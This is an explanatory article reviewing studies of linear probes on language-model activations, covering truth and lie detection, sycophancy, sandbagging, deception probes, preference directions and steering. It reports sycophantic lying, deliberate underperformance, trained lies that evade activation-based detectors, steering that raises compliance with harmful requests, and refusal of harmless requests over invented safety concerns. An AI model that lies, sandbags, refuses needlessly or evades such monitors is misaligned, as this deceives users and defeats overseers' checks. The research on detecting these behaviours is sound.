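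The unsupervised result is impressive, but its 30 scores provide less evidence than 30 independent tests would. Most pairs of unsupervised directions had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.7, so Maiya and colleagues had essentially found one direction six times and tested it on six datasets. The supervised directions had similarities close to zero.

Maiya and colleagues also trained probes on the ordinary pairs in LLMBar and tested them on the adversarial ones. Every method did worse on the adversarial pairs. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy dropped much less for the probes than for prompting on all but one of the adversarial subsets. The results were similar for four other models, and the probes' advantage was especially clear for the smallest, Gemma 2 2B.

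The results of Maiya and colleagues are a useful addition to the LLMBar results of Mukherjee and Sitaram. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained their probes on adversarial pairs, so the probes could have learned that the shorter answer usually wins in those pairs. Maiya and colleagues used no adversarial pairs in training, but their probes could still have learned to favor shorter answers if those also tend to win in the ordinary pairs.

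Transfer can also fail when a new task needs more steps. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of these cities are in Italy: Rome, Oslo, Lima, Milan, Cairo." A probe trained on similar statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city statements. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the two-city probe missed. With only two cities, the model can apparently check each fact separately, without keeping a count.

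Arithmetic showed the same pattern. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and those trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. There may have been little signal to transfer for the hardest sums, since with one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 on new ones.

Poulis and colleagues didn't compare these results with the models' own answers, so it is unclear how often the models could solve the harder problems. Their largest model had about 9 billion parameters, and a larger one might represent the results of these calculations more clearly. The finding suggests caution about training a probe for an LLM judge on short factual answers and using it to check long calculations.

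### New motives for speaking

A probe for truth might also detect dishonesty, since a dishonest speaker often says false things. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B. They began with five kinds of true and false claims: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. For example, "Peter Pan can fly" is true in fiction. For the ethical claims, they described an action and had the assistant call it wrong or not wrong.

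Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, wrote about 1,200 claims of each kind except ethics, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. Some of the false versions change a number or substitute a wrong name instead of using the word "not", which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting negation.

To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions on science, technology and maths. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert who preferred a particular option. If the model had first chosen A but switched to D when the expert preferred D, they counted the new answer as a lie. This happened 8.5% of the time. For an honest comparison, they kept the question and biography but had the expert prefer A, and the model answered A. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

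The other dataset, which the researchers call expectation-inverted, uses true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell. The prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Only the false statements do what the user asked, so the researchers count the true ones as lies.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | New items of the same kind | Above 0.95 |
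| Definitions | Facts about the world | 0.99 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Either lying dataset | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitions | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. Their scores on those four may be slightly high, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and fitting method that transferred best between the same five kinds. That choice can't explain why the probes then failed on the lying data.

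On the expectation-inverted dataset, a probe that read only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, because the labels are reversed. A probe that read only whether a statement did what the user asked would score near 1, so a score near 0.55 fits neither case. Probes trained on this dataset scored 0.28 on ordinary claims. Reversing their outputs would raise this to 0.72, so they had partly learned to read literal truth with the sign reversed.

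The failure on sycophantic lying is more surprising. In one version of the dataset, Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model first answered correctly. The lies in that version are also factually wrong, so a probe that detected factual truth in general should have caught them, but the results were essentially the same.

However, the type of statement changed along with the motive. The truth probes were trained on simple claims, while the lies were option letters given in answer to exam questions. A useful control would test the same probes on wrong answers to these questions with no expert in the prompt. If the probes failed there too, the format or difficulty of the questions would explain at least part of the result.

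The model's training also affects how well a probe works on unfamiliar data. Ying and colleagues left out the ethical claims, used a stronger penalty, and tested probes trained on the remaining kinds on sycophantic lying. The probes scored 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model and 0.59 for the 8-billion one, but 0.74 for the versions without chat training. The questions have the same format for both versions, so format alone can't explain the gap. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only with the stronger penalty.

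A probe that catches prompted lies may also miss lies that a model has learned to tell. In *Did you lie?*, researchers trained 13 reasoning models to say things that contradicted the beliefs in their written reasoning. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when training had produced it.

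Some deception involves no false statement. A seller who says "the previous owner never complained", when there was no previous owner, may mislead the buyer without saying anything strictly false. Berger (2026) found that some models reliably deceived in this way, in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss such answers, so training data for a deception probe should include true but misleading statements.

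### Training probes that transfer better

The most direct way to improve transfer is to train on more kinds of data. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lying, it did about as well on each kind as a probe trained on that kind alone. They also cite Junteng Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred much better.

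The combined probe of Ying and colleagues was trained on examples of sycophantic lying, though, so its success on new examples doesn't show that it would detect an unfamiliar kind of lie. A researcher could test that by leaving one kind of lie out of the training data, testing the probe on it, and repeating this for every kind.

Another approach is to remove the parts of the activations that seem specific to the training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on the Roleplaying data with Llama 3.1 8B. They tested it on a model's report about insider trading, on its reply when asked to confirm what it had done, and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

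Yoo and Skapars first reduced the training activations to their 100 main components. For each component, they gave a language model the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and had it describe the difference and rate how likely that difference was to matter in other settings. They kept the 19 components that got the highest rating in two separate runs, and trained a logistic regression on their values. The selection used no data from the new settings.

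The table compares this probe with three others. One used the full activations. Another used the components that worked best on labelled examples from the new setting, but its weights still came from Roleplaying. The last was trained on the new setting.

| AUROC | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
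| Components chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the new setting | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For the report, the language model's choice of components closed 78% of the gap between the full activations and the components chosen with labels, but for sandbagging it closed only 25%. The confirmation test was less informative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

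Using fewer components doesn't alone explain the gain. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse on the report and on sandbagging, as did the 81 the language model had left out. Choosing the components the original probe weighted most heavily was no better than using the full activations. These results come from one model and one training dataset, so other probes may benefit less.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) used the model's behaviour under different characters to choose the components. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and also included the default assistant. Each character answered the same ten questions, and they averaged the activations over its answers to get one vector per character.

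The first principal component of these vectors separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. Mahadik and Skapars then projected the activations from ordinary training examples onto the top three components and fitted a probe to those three numbers instead of the full activation. They did the same for sycophancy, with five sycophantic characters and five critical ones.

The tests used five datasets for each behaviour. The three-number probes beat ordinary probes for most pairs of different training and test datasets, but sometimes did worse when trained and tested on the same dataset. The gains were largest where ordinary probes transferred poorly. For example, the sycophancy datasets fell into two groups. Ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, and the three-number probes improved transfer between the groups.

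Some individual comparisons are very noisy. The smallest sycophancy test set has 22 items, which gives an AUROC of 0.7 a 95% margin of error of about 0.22. The general pattern across many pairs is more reliable than any single pair, but the pairs aren't independent because they share training and test sets. Mahadik and Skapars found broadly similar results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

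## Interpreting success and failure on unfamiliar data

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on definitions using Llama 3.3 70B, and it ranked true statements about the world above false ones almost perfectly. The model may have a general sense of truth, but there are other possible explanations for this score.

| Explanation | Example | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes one general judgement. | The same direction separates true from false in every subject. | Erase what predicts truth in one subject and see whether probes fail on the others. |
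| Both datasets contain the same cue. | False statements use rarer words in both. | Reverse the cue in the new data. |
| The probe combines general and specific directions. | Part of its score comes from truth in general and part from a pattern found only in definitions. | Remove directions one at a time and refit. |
| The model confuses two judgements that people keep apart. | It rates a sentence as less grammatical when the sentence describes cruelty. | Vary the two properties independently and compare the model with people. |

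Several of these can hold at once, and the first three also bear on what it means when a probe fails.

### When transfer fails

A probe may transfer poorly because the model has no direction that works on both kinds of data, or because it has one but the training data did not favor it over other directions.

Suppose activations contain two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in every dataset. The second is 3 for true statements and −3 for false ones in the training data, but in the new data it varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 3, regardless of whether the statement is true. A difference-of-means probe fitted to the training data has the direction (2, 6), so it relies mostly on the second number, and its AUROC on the new data is only 0.56. The direction (1, 0) would separate true from false perfectly in both datasets.

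Fitting a probe to the new data, as Haller and colleagues did with altered statements, shows whether a probe can find any signal there. If a probe trained on both the original and new data works on both, a suitable direction exists, but training on the original data alone didn't find it. It also helps to check how else the datasets differ. Poulis and colleagues found that their probes transferred badly from easy statements to hard ones, but they point out that the hard statements are also longer.

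Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran these checks in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (factual claims). Across eight models, the average AUROC on the three new datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Probes fitted to each new dataset did much better, scoring 0.79 to 0.95 on FEVER, for example. The models therefore did represent the information, but the direction learned from TruthfulQA did not capture it.

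They then trained on three of the four datasets and tested on the one left out. The table gives averages over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER for four of the models.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three datasets, tested on another |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |

Because the test dataset wasn't used in training, the gains for the three larger models must come from something it shares with the training datasets, but that need not be correctness in general. TruthfulQA is an unusual dataset, and SciQ may resemble CommonsenseQA more than TruthfulQA does. A probe trained on SciQ alone might have achieved much of the gain, but the only single-dataset probes in the comparison were trained on TruthfulQA. GPT-2's failure is also hard to interpret, because the study's models with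 fewer than a billion parameters were all base models and the larger ones were all instruction-trained. The failure could be due to GPT-2's size or its lack of instruction training.

### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues propose that a model represents truth with many directions, some of which work for every kind of statement, some for several kinds and some for only one. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. It would explain why some researchers find a general truth direction while others find that truth probes fail on new data.

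Their first piece of evidence is that a probe trained on all their kinds of truth and lying works on all of them, even though probes trained on factual truth nearly fail on sycophantic lies. So a single direction works on all these kinds, but it could be a sum of directions that each work on only some of them. Suppose the first number of an activation separates true from false definitions, the second separates honest answers from sycophantic ones, and each is zero for the other kind of item. The direction (1, 1) then works on both kinds, although neither number does so alone.

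Repeated projection gives a stricter test. The researcher trains a probe on all the kinds together, removes the component of every activation along the probe's direction, and trains another probe on the remainder. Each round gives a direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. In the patchwork example, this process stops after one round. Removing the component along (1, 1) turns both a true definition, (1, 0), and a sycophantic answer, (0, −1), into (0.5, −0.5). They now have identical activations but opposite labels, so no second probe can classify both correctly.

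Ying and colleagues found several such directions, one after another. The first had an accuracy of between 0.85 and 1.00 on each kind of data, and later ones also did well on every kind. This rules out the simplest patchwork, in which each kind of truth has only one direction of its own. It doesn't rule out a patchwork in which each kind has several redundant directions, because each round could then combine a fresh set. The researchers suggest that the general directions may be sums of specific ones, partly because adding specific directions to the activations favoured correct answers more than adding general ones did.

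To find the specific directions, they first removed the general directions and those shared by only some kinds of data. They then fitted new probes to one kind of data at a time. Most of these probes were accurate on the kind they were trained on and close to chance on the others.

Another experiment shows that even near-perfect transfer doesn't imply a single direction. The researchers erased all the information that a linear probe could use to classify one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the other kinds. The new probes still classified their own kinds almost perfectly, but they failed on the erased kind and on some of the others. If every kind relied on the same direction, erasing it for definitions would have made the probes for facts fail too.

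The pattern of failures depended on which kind of direction the researchers had erased. They fitted these results with a simple model in which any group of domains can share a set of directions. The best fit gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. This estimate depends on the fitting method, which favours a small number of shared sets, so I trust the erasure results more.

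Some of the specific directions may have little to do with truth. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the claims, and its false definitions may share one incidental feature while its false claims about fiction share another. A probe could learn either feature, do well on new claims from the same source and fail elsewhere, just as it would if it had learned a specific truth direction. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written data may contain such features. Testing the specific directions on human-written claims of the same kind would help to show whether they track truth or these features.

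### Measuring the similarity of two probes

The angle between two probes' directions, usually measured by its cosine, is a flawed guide to whether the probes read the same thing. The cosine is 1 for directions that match, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It treats every dimension of the activation equally, but activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions matter much.

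They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance of the test data, Σ:

similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)).

Suppose one probe has the direction w_A = (1, 2) and another has w_B = (1, −2). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, so the probes seem to disagree. But suppose the first number has a variance of 100 in the test data, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The weighted similarity is then

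(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 × (−2)) / (100 + 4) = 96/104 = 0.92.

Four items with these variances show why.

| Activation | Score from w_A | Score from w_B |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 12 | 8 |
| (10, −1) | 8 | 12 |
| (−10, 1) | −8 | −12 |
| (−10, −1) | −12 | −8 |

The two probes' scores have the same sign on every item because the first number dominates both scores. The correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.92, the same as the weighted similarity, because the similarity formula is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, written in terms of their weights. The similarity therefore depends on the test data. If the variances were 1 and 100 instead, it would be −0.995.

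Across the pairs of datasets tested, the weighted similarity predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. (R² is the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains.) The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs and did not distinguish the pair of definitions and facts, where the transferred probe's AUROC was 0.99, from the pair of sycophantic lies and definitions, where it was 0.60.

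Ying and colleagues leave the reason for such a close fit to future work, but much of it follows from the formula. If w_B is the least-squares probe for the test data, the similarity equals

(correlation of probe A's scores with the labels) / (correlation of probe B's scores with the labels).

Probe B classified its own kind of data almost perfectly in these experiments, so the denominator varies little and the similarity is close to a measure of how well probe A does on the test data. For two equally common classes with normally distributed scores, correlations with the label of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to AUROCs of 0.56, 0.67, 0.79 and 0.92, which is almost a straight line. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression instead of least squares, so the relation is only approximate for their probes.

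So the R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence about how models represent truth than it may seem. The measure also can't replace a transfer test, because computing it requires a probe fitted to labelled data from the new setting. It mainly shows that a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence that two probes read different things. For example, the near-zero cosines that Maiya and colleagues found between their supervised probes don't show that each task has its own kind of judgement.

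Two probes can also disagree strongly when the cosine between their directions is low. *The Confidence Manifold* includes a fifth dataset, HaluEval, which the researchers left out of their transfer averages. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The researchers describe the two directions as essentially perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. But if the two probes' scores were unrelated, we would expect the TruthfulQA probes to have an AUROC of about 0.5 on HaluEval. An AUROC of 0.18 corresponds to a correlation with the labels of about −0.54, so in at least one model, the TruthfulQA probe usually ranked HaluEval's correct answers below its incorrect ones.

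### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues' truth probes detected sycophantic lies better in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in the chat assistants post-trained from them. The difference appeared across layers, so it doesn't depend on choosing a particular layer. The weighted similarity between the truth and sycophancy directions was also higher in the base models, but this is largely the same result in another form.

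They conclude that post-training pushes sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But the separation can't come entirely from post-training, because the base models' scores were also below 0.75. The comparison also doesn't show that the change in directions causes sycophancy, since post-training could increase sycophancy in some other way and change the directions as a side effect.

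Some of the "lies", in which the model switches to an expert's answer, may also be honest changes of mind. Suppose the model initially gives option A a probability of 0.6, option D 0.15 and the other two 0.125 each. An expert who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, then picks D. By Bayes' rule, the probability of D rises to

(0.15 × 0.9) / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.033) = 0.83.

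A model that took the expert's opinion as evidence would now believe D. A probe that read its belief would classify the new answer as true, just as it would in the honest examples. The probe's AUROC would then be about 0.5, close to the 0.55 that Ying and colleagues observed in the 70-billion-parameter chat model.

Llama's behaviour fits this account, since it switched less often when it was confident in its original answer or when that answer was correct. The researchers kept only questions that the model first answered correctly or with more than 50% confidence, but this doesn't solve the problem because the example above could pass both filters. Researchers could check this by replacing the expert with someone who admits to knowing nothing about the subject. If the model still switched, it would be harder to explain the switch as a response to evidence.

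### One axis for "good" and "true"

Some researchers claim that models judge very different things along a single direction. Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) reported an early result of this kind in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*. They gave OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 pairs of everyday situations, such as a new toothbrush with soft bristles and one that hurts the gums. They put each pair in both orders, subtracted one embedding from the other and took the first principal component. They used labels only to fix the sign of this direction, which picked the more pleasant situation in 73.7% of pairs. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6% after training on the whole dataset. The 73.7% was the best result from many combinations of model and prompt, so it is probably a little high.

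In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the much broader claim that models judge what is good and what is true along one shared axis. They call it the Valence-Assent Axis, where valence is how positive or negative something is and assent is acceptance of a claim.

They first asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They selected 134 statements so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. The judgement axis was the first principal component of the activations just before the answer. At layer 28 of 48, it accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and positions along it correlated with the model's decision at 0.892. When the model instead rated its support from 0 to 9, the first component was similar, correlating with the original one at 0.761.

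They then found two more axes in the same way. The valence axis came from having the model classify words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative, and the truth axis came from having it judge whether claims about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", were right or wrong. The words' positions on the valence and judgement axes correlated at 0.964, and the claims' positions on the truth and judgement axes correlated at 0.995.

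These figures are less striking than they look, because a correlation between positions is the covariance-weighted similarity again. The correlations between the axes themselves, compared entry by entry, were only 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth. Suppose the truth axis has a variance of 100 and every direction perpendicular to it has a variance of 1. An axis whose ordinary cosine with it is 0.64 would then give positions that correlate at

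(0.64 × 10) / √(0.64² × 100 + (1 − 0.64²) × 1) = 0.993.

Even a cosine of 0.2 would give a correlation of 0.90. The first principal component by definition has the largest variance in its data, so any axis that moderately overlaps with it will tend to produce a high correlation. The entry-by-entry figures still show substantial overlap, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have correlations close to zero. The evidence supports a shared component, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the axes for good and true are not identical.

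### Truth or readiness to say yes

The shared component might encode whether the model is about to answer yes, and have little to do with goodness or truth. Lu and colleagues read the activations just before the model answered, when they presumably already reflected the coming reply.

The axis can't encode the word "yes" itself, because the affirmative answers in the main tasks were "A", "positive" and "right", and the axis from the 0-to-9 ratings was similar. But each of these words still expresses agreement with what the prompt proposes. Each prompt also names the affirmative answer first, as in "Is it right or wrong?", so the axis could partly encode a preference for the first option. That preference can't fully explain the axis, since moving the activations along it also made the model choose positive words over negative ones when their order was balanced.

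The table uses AUROCs to compare how well positions on the axis predicted the model's own answers about alphabetical order with how well they predicted the correct answers.

| Model | Model's own answer | Correct answer | Accuracy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.000 | 0.706 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.969 | 0.748 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.938 | 0.999 | 0.78 |

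For Gemma and Llama, the axis clearly follows the model's answer instead of the truth. Half the claims were true, so Gemma's accuracy of 0.51 suggests that it gave the same answer almost every time. If so, its perfect score in the first column may rest on the few claims where it answered differently. Qwen2.5 14B is right so often that the two columns can hardly differ. The 72-billion-parameter model's axis predicts the correct answer better than it predicts the model's own answer, which it wouldn't do if it encoded only the answer the model was about to give.

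A tendency to answer "yes" is also different from a tendency to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in English, models lean towards answering "no" whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models were strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effects of an option's position, its label, the answer word and the verdict attached to it.

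A researcher could separate truth from the affirmative answer by asking about each statement in two ways.

| Statement | Question | Correct answer | Statement is true | Answer is affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper is a metal. | Is this true? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copper is a metal. | Is this false? | No | Yes | No |
| Copper is a gas. | Is this true? | No | No | No |
| Copper is a gas. | Is this false? | Yes | No | Yes |

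The last two columns match whenever the question is "Is this true?", so a probe trained only on that question could learn either one. On the question "Is this false?", a probe for truth would have an AUROC near 1, and a probe for the affirmative answer would have an AUROC near 0. Lu and colleagues' tasks correspond only to the first question.

The prompts that Poulis and colleagues used provide some indirect evidence. In one, they asked the model whether a statement was true or false. In another, they asked, "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?" The literal answer is yes for both true and false statements, so a probe that detected only the upcoming "yes" would have had no difference to learn from. Yet the truth directions from the two prompts were closely aligned. But a model may interpret the second question as asking whether the statement is true,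 as most people would.

I think "assent" is a good name for what the axis most likely encodes, and "truth" fits only where the model assents to true things. The evidence that the axis also encodes "good" is weaker. When a model supports a policy, it both assents to a statement and judges the policy favourably, and the task doesn't separate the two. Ying and colleagues' ethical data don't strengthen that evidence, because the labels record whether the assistant's verdict on an action is correct. "This is wrong" counts as true when the action is bad, so a probe that transfers from facts to ethics has detected correct moral verdicts, but not necessarily good actions.

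### A preference probe that detects falsehood

Gilg and colleagues tested the link between good and true in the opposite direction, by applying their preference probe to 500 true and 500 false commonsense claims. The average scores for true and false claims differed by about 1.9 standard deviations for Gemma-3-27B and 1.27 for Qwen-3.5-122B. If the scores are normally distributed, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82.

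One explanation is that the models represent truth as a kind of goodness. A simpler one is that they prefer honest tasks. In one version of the test, the prompt asked the model to say the statement, so when the statement was false, the model was being asked to say something false. The chat models had probably learned to avoid such requests. The training tasks also included harmful requests, some of which may have asked for misinformation. Readiness to say yes can't easily explain this result, because the test involved no yes-or-no question, but willingness to do what the user asks could.

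When a prompt described the model as a compulsive liar, Gemma's gap changed from 1.9 to −1.84. We would expect this reversal if the probe read what the current character would want to say, but not if it read truth regardless of context. However, under the ordinary prompt, a probe fitted to a separate text encoder distinguished true claims from false ones about as well as Gemma's did. So the basic result may require only that the text contains enough information to recognise falsehoods, and that falsehoods resemble tasks the model avoids.

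Gilg and colleagues also found several perpendicular directions that each predicted the model's choices on familiar tasks, and they don't claim theirs is the only preference direction. How closely truth and goodness appear to be linked could therefore depend on which preference probe is used.

### Kinds of value that the model confuses

Even when transfer shows that a model treats two judgements alike, people may treat them differently. Cho and colleagues call this value entanglement. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05) on their crossed sentences, but the ratings from Qwen2.5 7B correlated at 0.46 and those from Gemma 3 27B at 0.40.

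For example, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77, on a scale from −10 to 10, to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult." It gave 9.29 to an equally well-formed sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water projects.

The confusion runs mostly in one direction. The table shows how strongly four models' ratings correlate with people's.

| Model | Moral ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings |
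|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.96 |

Bad grammar has almost no effect on the models' moral ratings, but morality accounts for about a fifth (0.45²) of the variation in Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings. The last two models show little sign of this problem. However, GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value show a similar confusion with morality. They correlated at 0.46 with people's moral ratings of the same actions, although the actual prices were unrelated to morality.

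The activations show a similar pattern. Cho and colleagues projected the sentences onto separate directions for morality and grammar in Qwen2.5 7B, and the two sets of positions correlated at 0.75 in the layer where the correlation was highest. As with Lu and colleagues' axes, such a correlation can be high even when the directions overlap only moderately. It can also change between layers. For morality and price, it was 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17. The ratings are more convincing evidence because they don't depend on the choice of layer.

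The amount of entanglement between morality and grammar had almost no relation to model size, but it tended to be similar for models from the same family. Cho and colleagues compared three families before and after instruction training and found entanglement in the activations at both stages. They suggest that it may begin when models learn from text that uses "good" to describe deeds, sentences and objects.

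A probe can therefore succeed on a transfer test by reproducing the model's mistake. Suppose we train a probe to match Qwen2.5 7B's own grammar ratings and then test whether its scores distinguish good actions from bad ones. If the scores had a correlation of 0.45 with a balanced good-or-bad label, the AUROC would be about 0.76. Without the human ratings, we might take this as evidence of a general sense of quality, but a probe that matched human judgement better would score close to 0.5.

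The same check would help test the claim about good and true. A researcher could write true and false statements, some pleasant and some unpleasant, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer" (true but unpleasant) and "Smoking prevents lung cancer" (false but pleasant), and have people rate each for truth and pleasantness. If a truth probe scored pleasant falsehoods higher than unpleasant truths, it would be unsafe for checking facts, even if it transferred well between ordinary datasets.

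For an LLM judge, the two qualities might be coherence and factual consistency. Human ratings of these may be correlated too, since a careful writer often achieves both, so some transfer between the probes can be appropriate. But if human ratings of the two correlate at 0.3 and the probes' scores correlate at 0.7, a coherent summary with invented facts will probably get a higher consistency score than people would give it.

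## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can transfer to every dataset a researcher tries and still read something that has no effect on the model's output. Interventions can test for this, but their results can look contradictory. In one model, adding a probe direction gave almost complete control over the model's choices, but deleting the same direction changed almost nothing.

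### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering along a probe direction p changes an activation x to x + ap, where the researcher chooses a. Ablation changes it to

x′ = x − (x·p / p·p)p.

Suppose the activation is x = (3, 1) and the probe direction is p = (1, 1). Then x·p = 4 and p·p = 2, so removing the component of x along p gives x′ = (3, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (1, −1), and x′·p = 0. Subtracting the component twice reverses it, giving (−1, −3), which is as long as x but has a score of −4 instead of 4. Patching replaces the whole activation with one from another run, such as (−2, 1).

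The effect on a verdict depends on what the later layers do with x. Suppose each model picks Choice 1 when its margin is positive. In the table, model A's margin is the first number, and model B's is the first number minus the second.

| Operation | Activation | Probe score | Margin in model A | Margin in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Steering, a = 1 | (4, 2) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
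| Ablation | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversal | (−1, −3) | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| Patching | (−2, 1) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

In model B, changing the activation along p has no effect, however well the probe predicts the labels. Patching still flips the verdict, so a successful patch doesn't show that p matters. In model A, p matters, but ablation only reduces the margin from 3 to 1, and the verdict stays the same. Recording only verdicts would miss this effect, so it is better to record the margin too.

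| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering changes the output | The model responds to the direction. | It may rely on something else in ordinary runs. |
| Steering has no effect | The model doesn't respond at that layer, token and strength. | Another layer, token or strength might work. |
| Ablation changes the output | The model needed something that the ablation removed. | The ablation may have damaged other information. |
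| Ablation has no effect | The model can manage without the direction. | Other directions may carry the same information. |
| Patching changes the output | That activation contains enough to change the output. | Any part of the activation could be responsible. |
| Patching has no effect | Changing that activation alone isn't enough. | Other tokens may hold the information or may have read it already. |

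A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so steering and ablation both need a comparison with random directions. It also helps to check that the model's answers on unrelated tasks stay the same.

### Steering a model's choices

Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, added their preference direction to the activations of one task's tokens, and subtracted it from the other's. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the average length of an activation. At layer 23, the chance that the model chose the task with the added direction rose from about 0.01 at a strength of −0.06 to about 0.99 at 0.06. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The preference direction also shifted choices between a harmful task and a benign one, and it did so for all six characters they tested.

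They settled on the range of strengths after seeing the results, but that can't explain such a large effect. A more serious concern is that the steered activations may not resemble ordinary ones. The push is 6% of an activation's length, while a random direction in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional activations typically accounts for only 1/√5,376, or about 1.4%. Comparing the push with the normal spread of the probe's scores would show how unusual it is.

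The direction also affects behavior beyond the choice between two tasks. On open-ended prompts, positive steering raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and negative steering made it refuse some harmless requests over invented safety concerns. Strong positive steering also made it refuse some tasks as beneath it, so the direction doesn't simply control obedience.

The same method failed on Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe predicted that model's preferences better. The probe's correlation with utilities was 0.946 for Qwen and 0.874 for Gemma at layer 23, but steering changed the chance of choosing a task by only 0.06 for Qwen, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. Much stronger steering didn't help. The test used only ten pairs, too few to distinguish 0.06 from zero but enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemma's. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each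 token through only some of its components, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering at a single layer may work less well in such models.

### Steering the reasons for a verdict

Steering can change a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Lu and colleagues had models reason before answering and steered them along the judgement axis, the direction that separated support from opposition. When steered, Qwen2.5-14B wrongly claimed that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet and concluded from this that "ice" comes before "house". On a question about toads and frogs, it emphasised their differences when steered towards "no" and their taxonomic relationship when steered towards "yes".

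In all eight models Lu and colleagues tested, steering against the truth mostly turned sound reasoning into what they call coherent hallucinations, in which false reasoning supports a false answer. Less often, the reasoning stayed correct but contradicted the answer. Another language model classified the reasoning, and its ratings of factual correctness and logical consistency agreed closely with experts' ratings on a sample of 120 answers.

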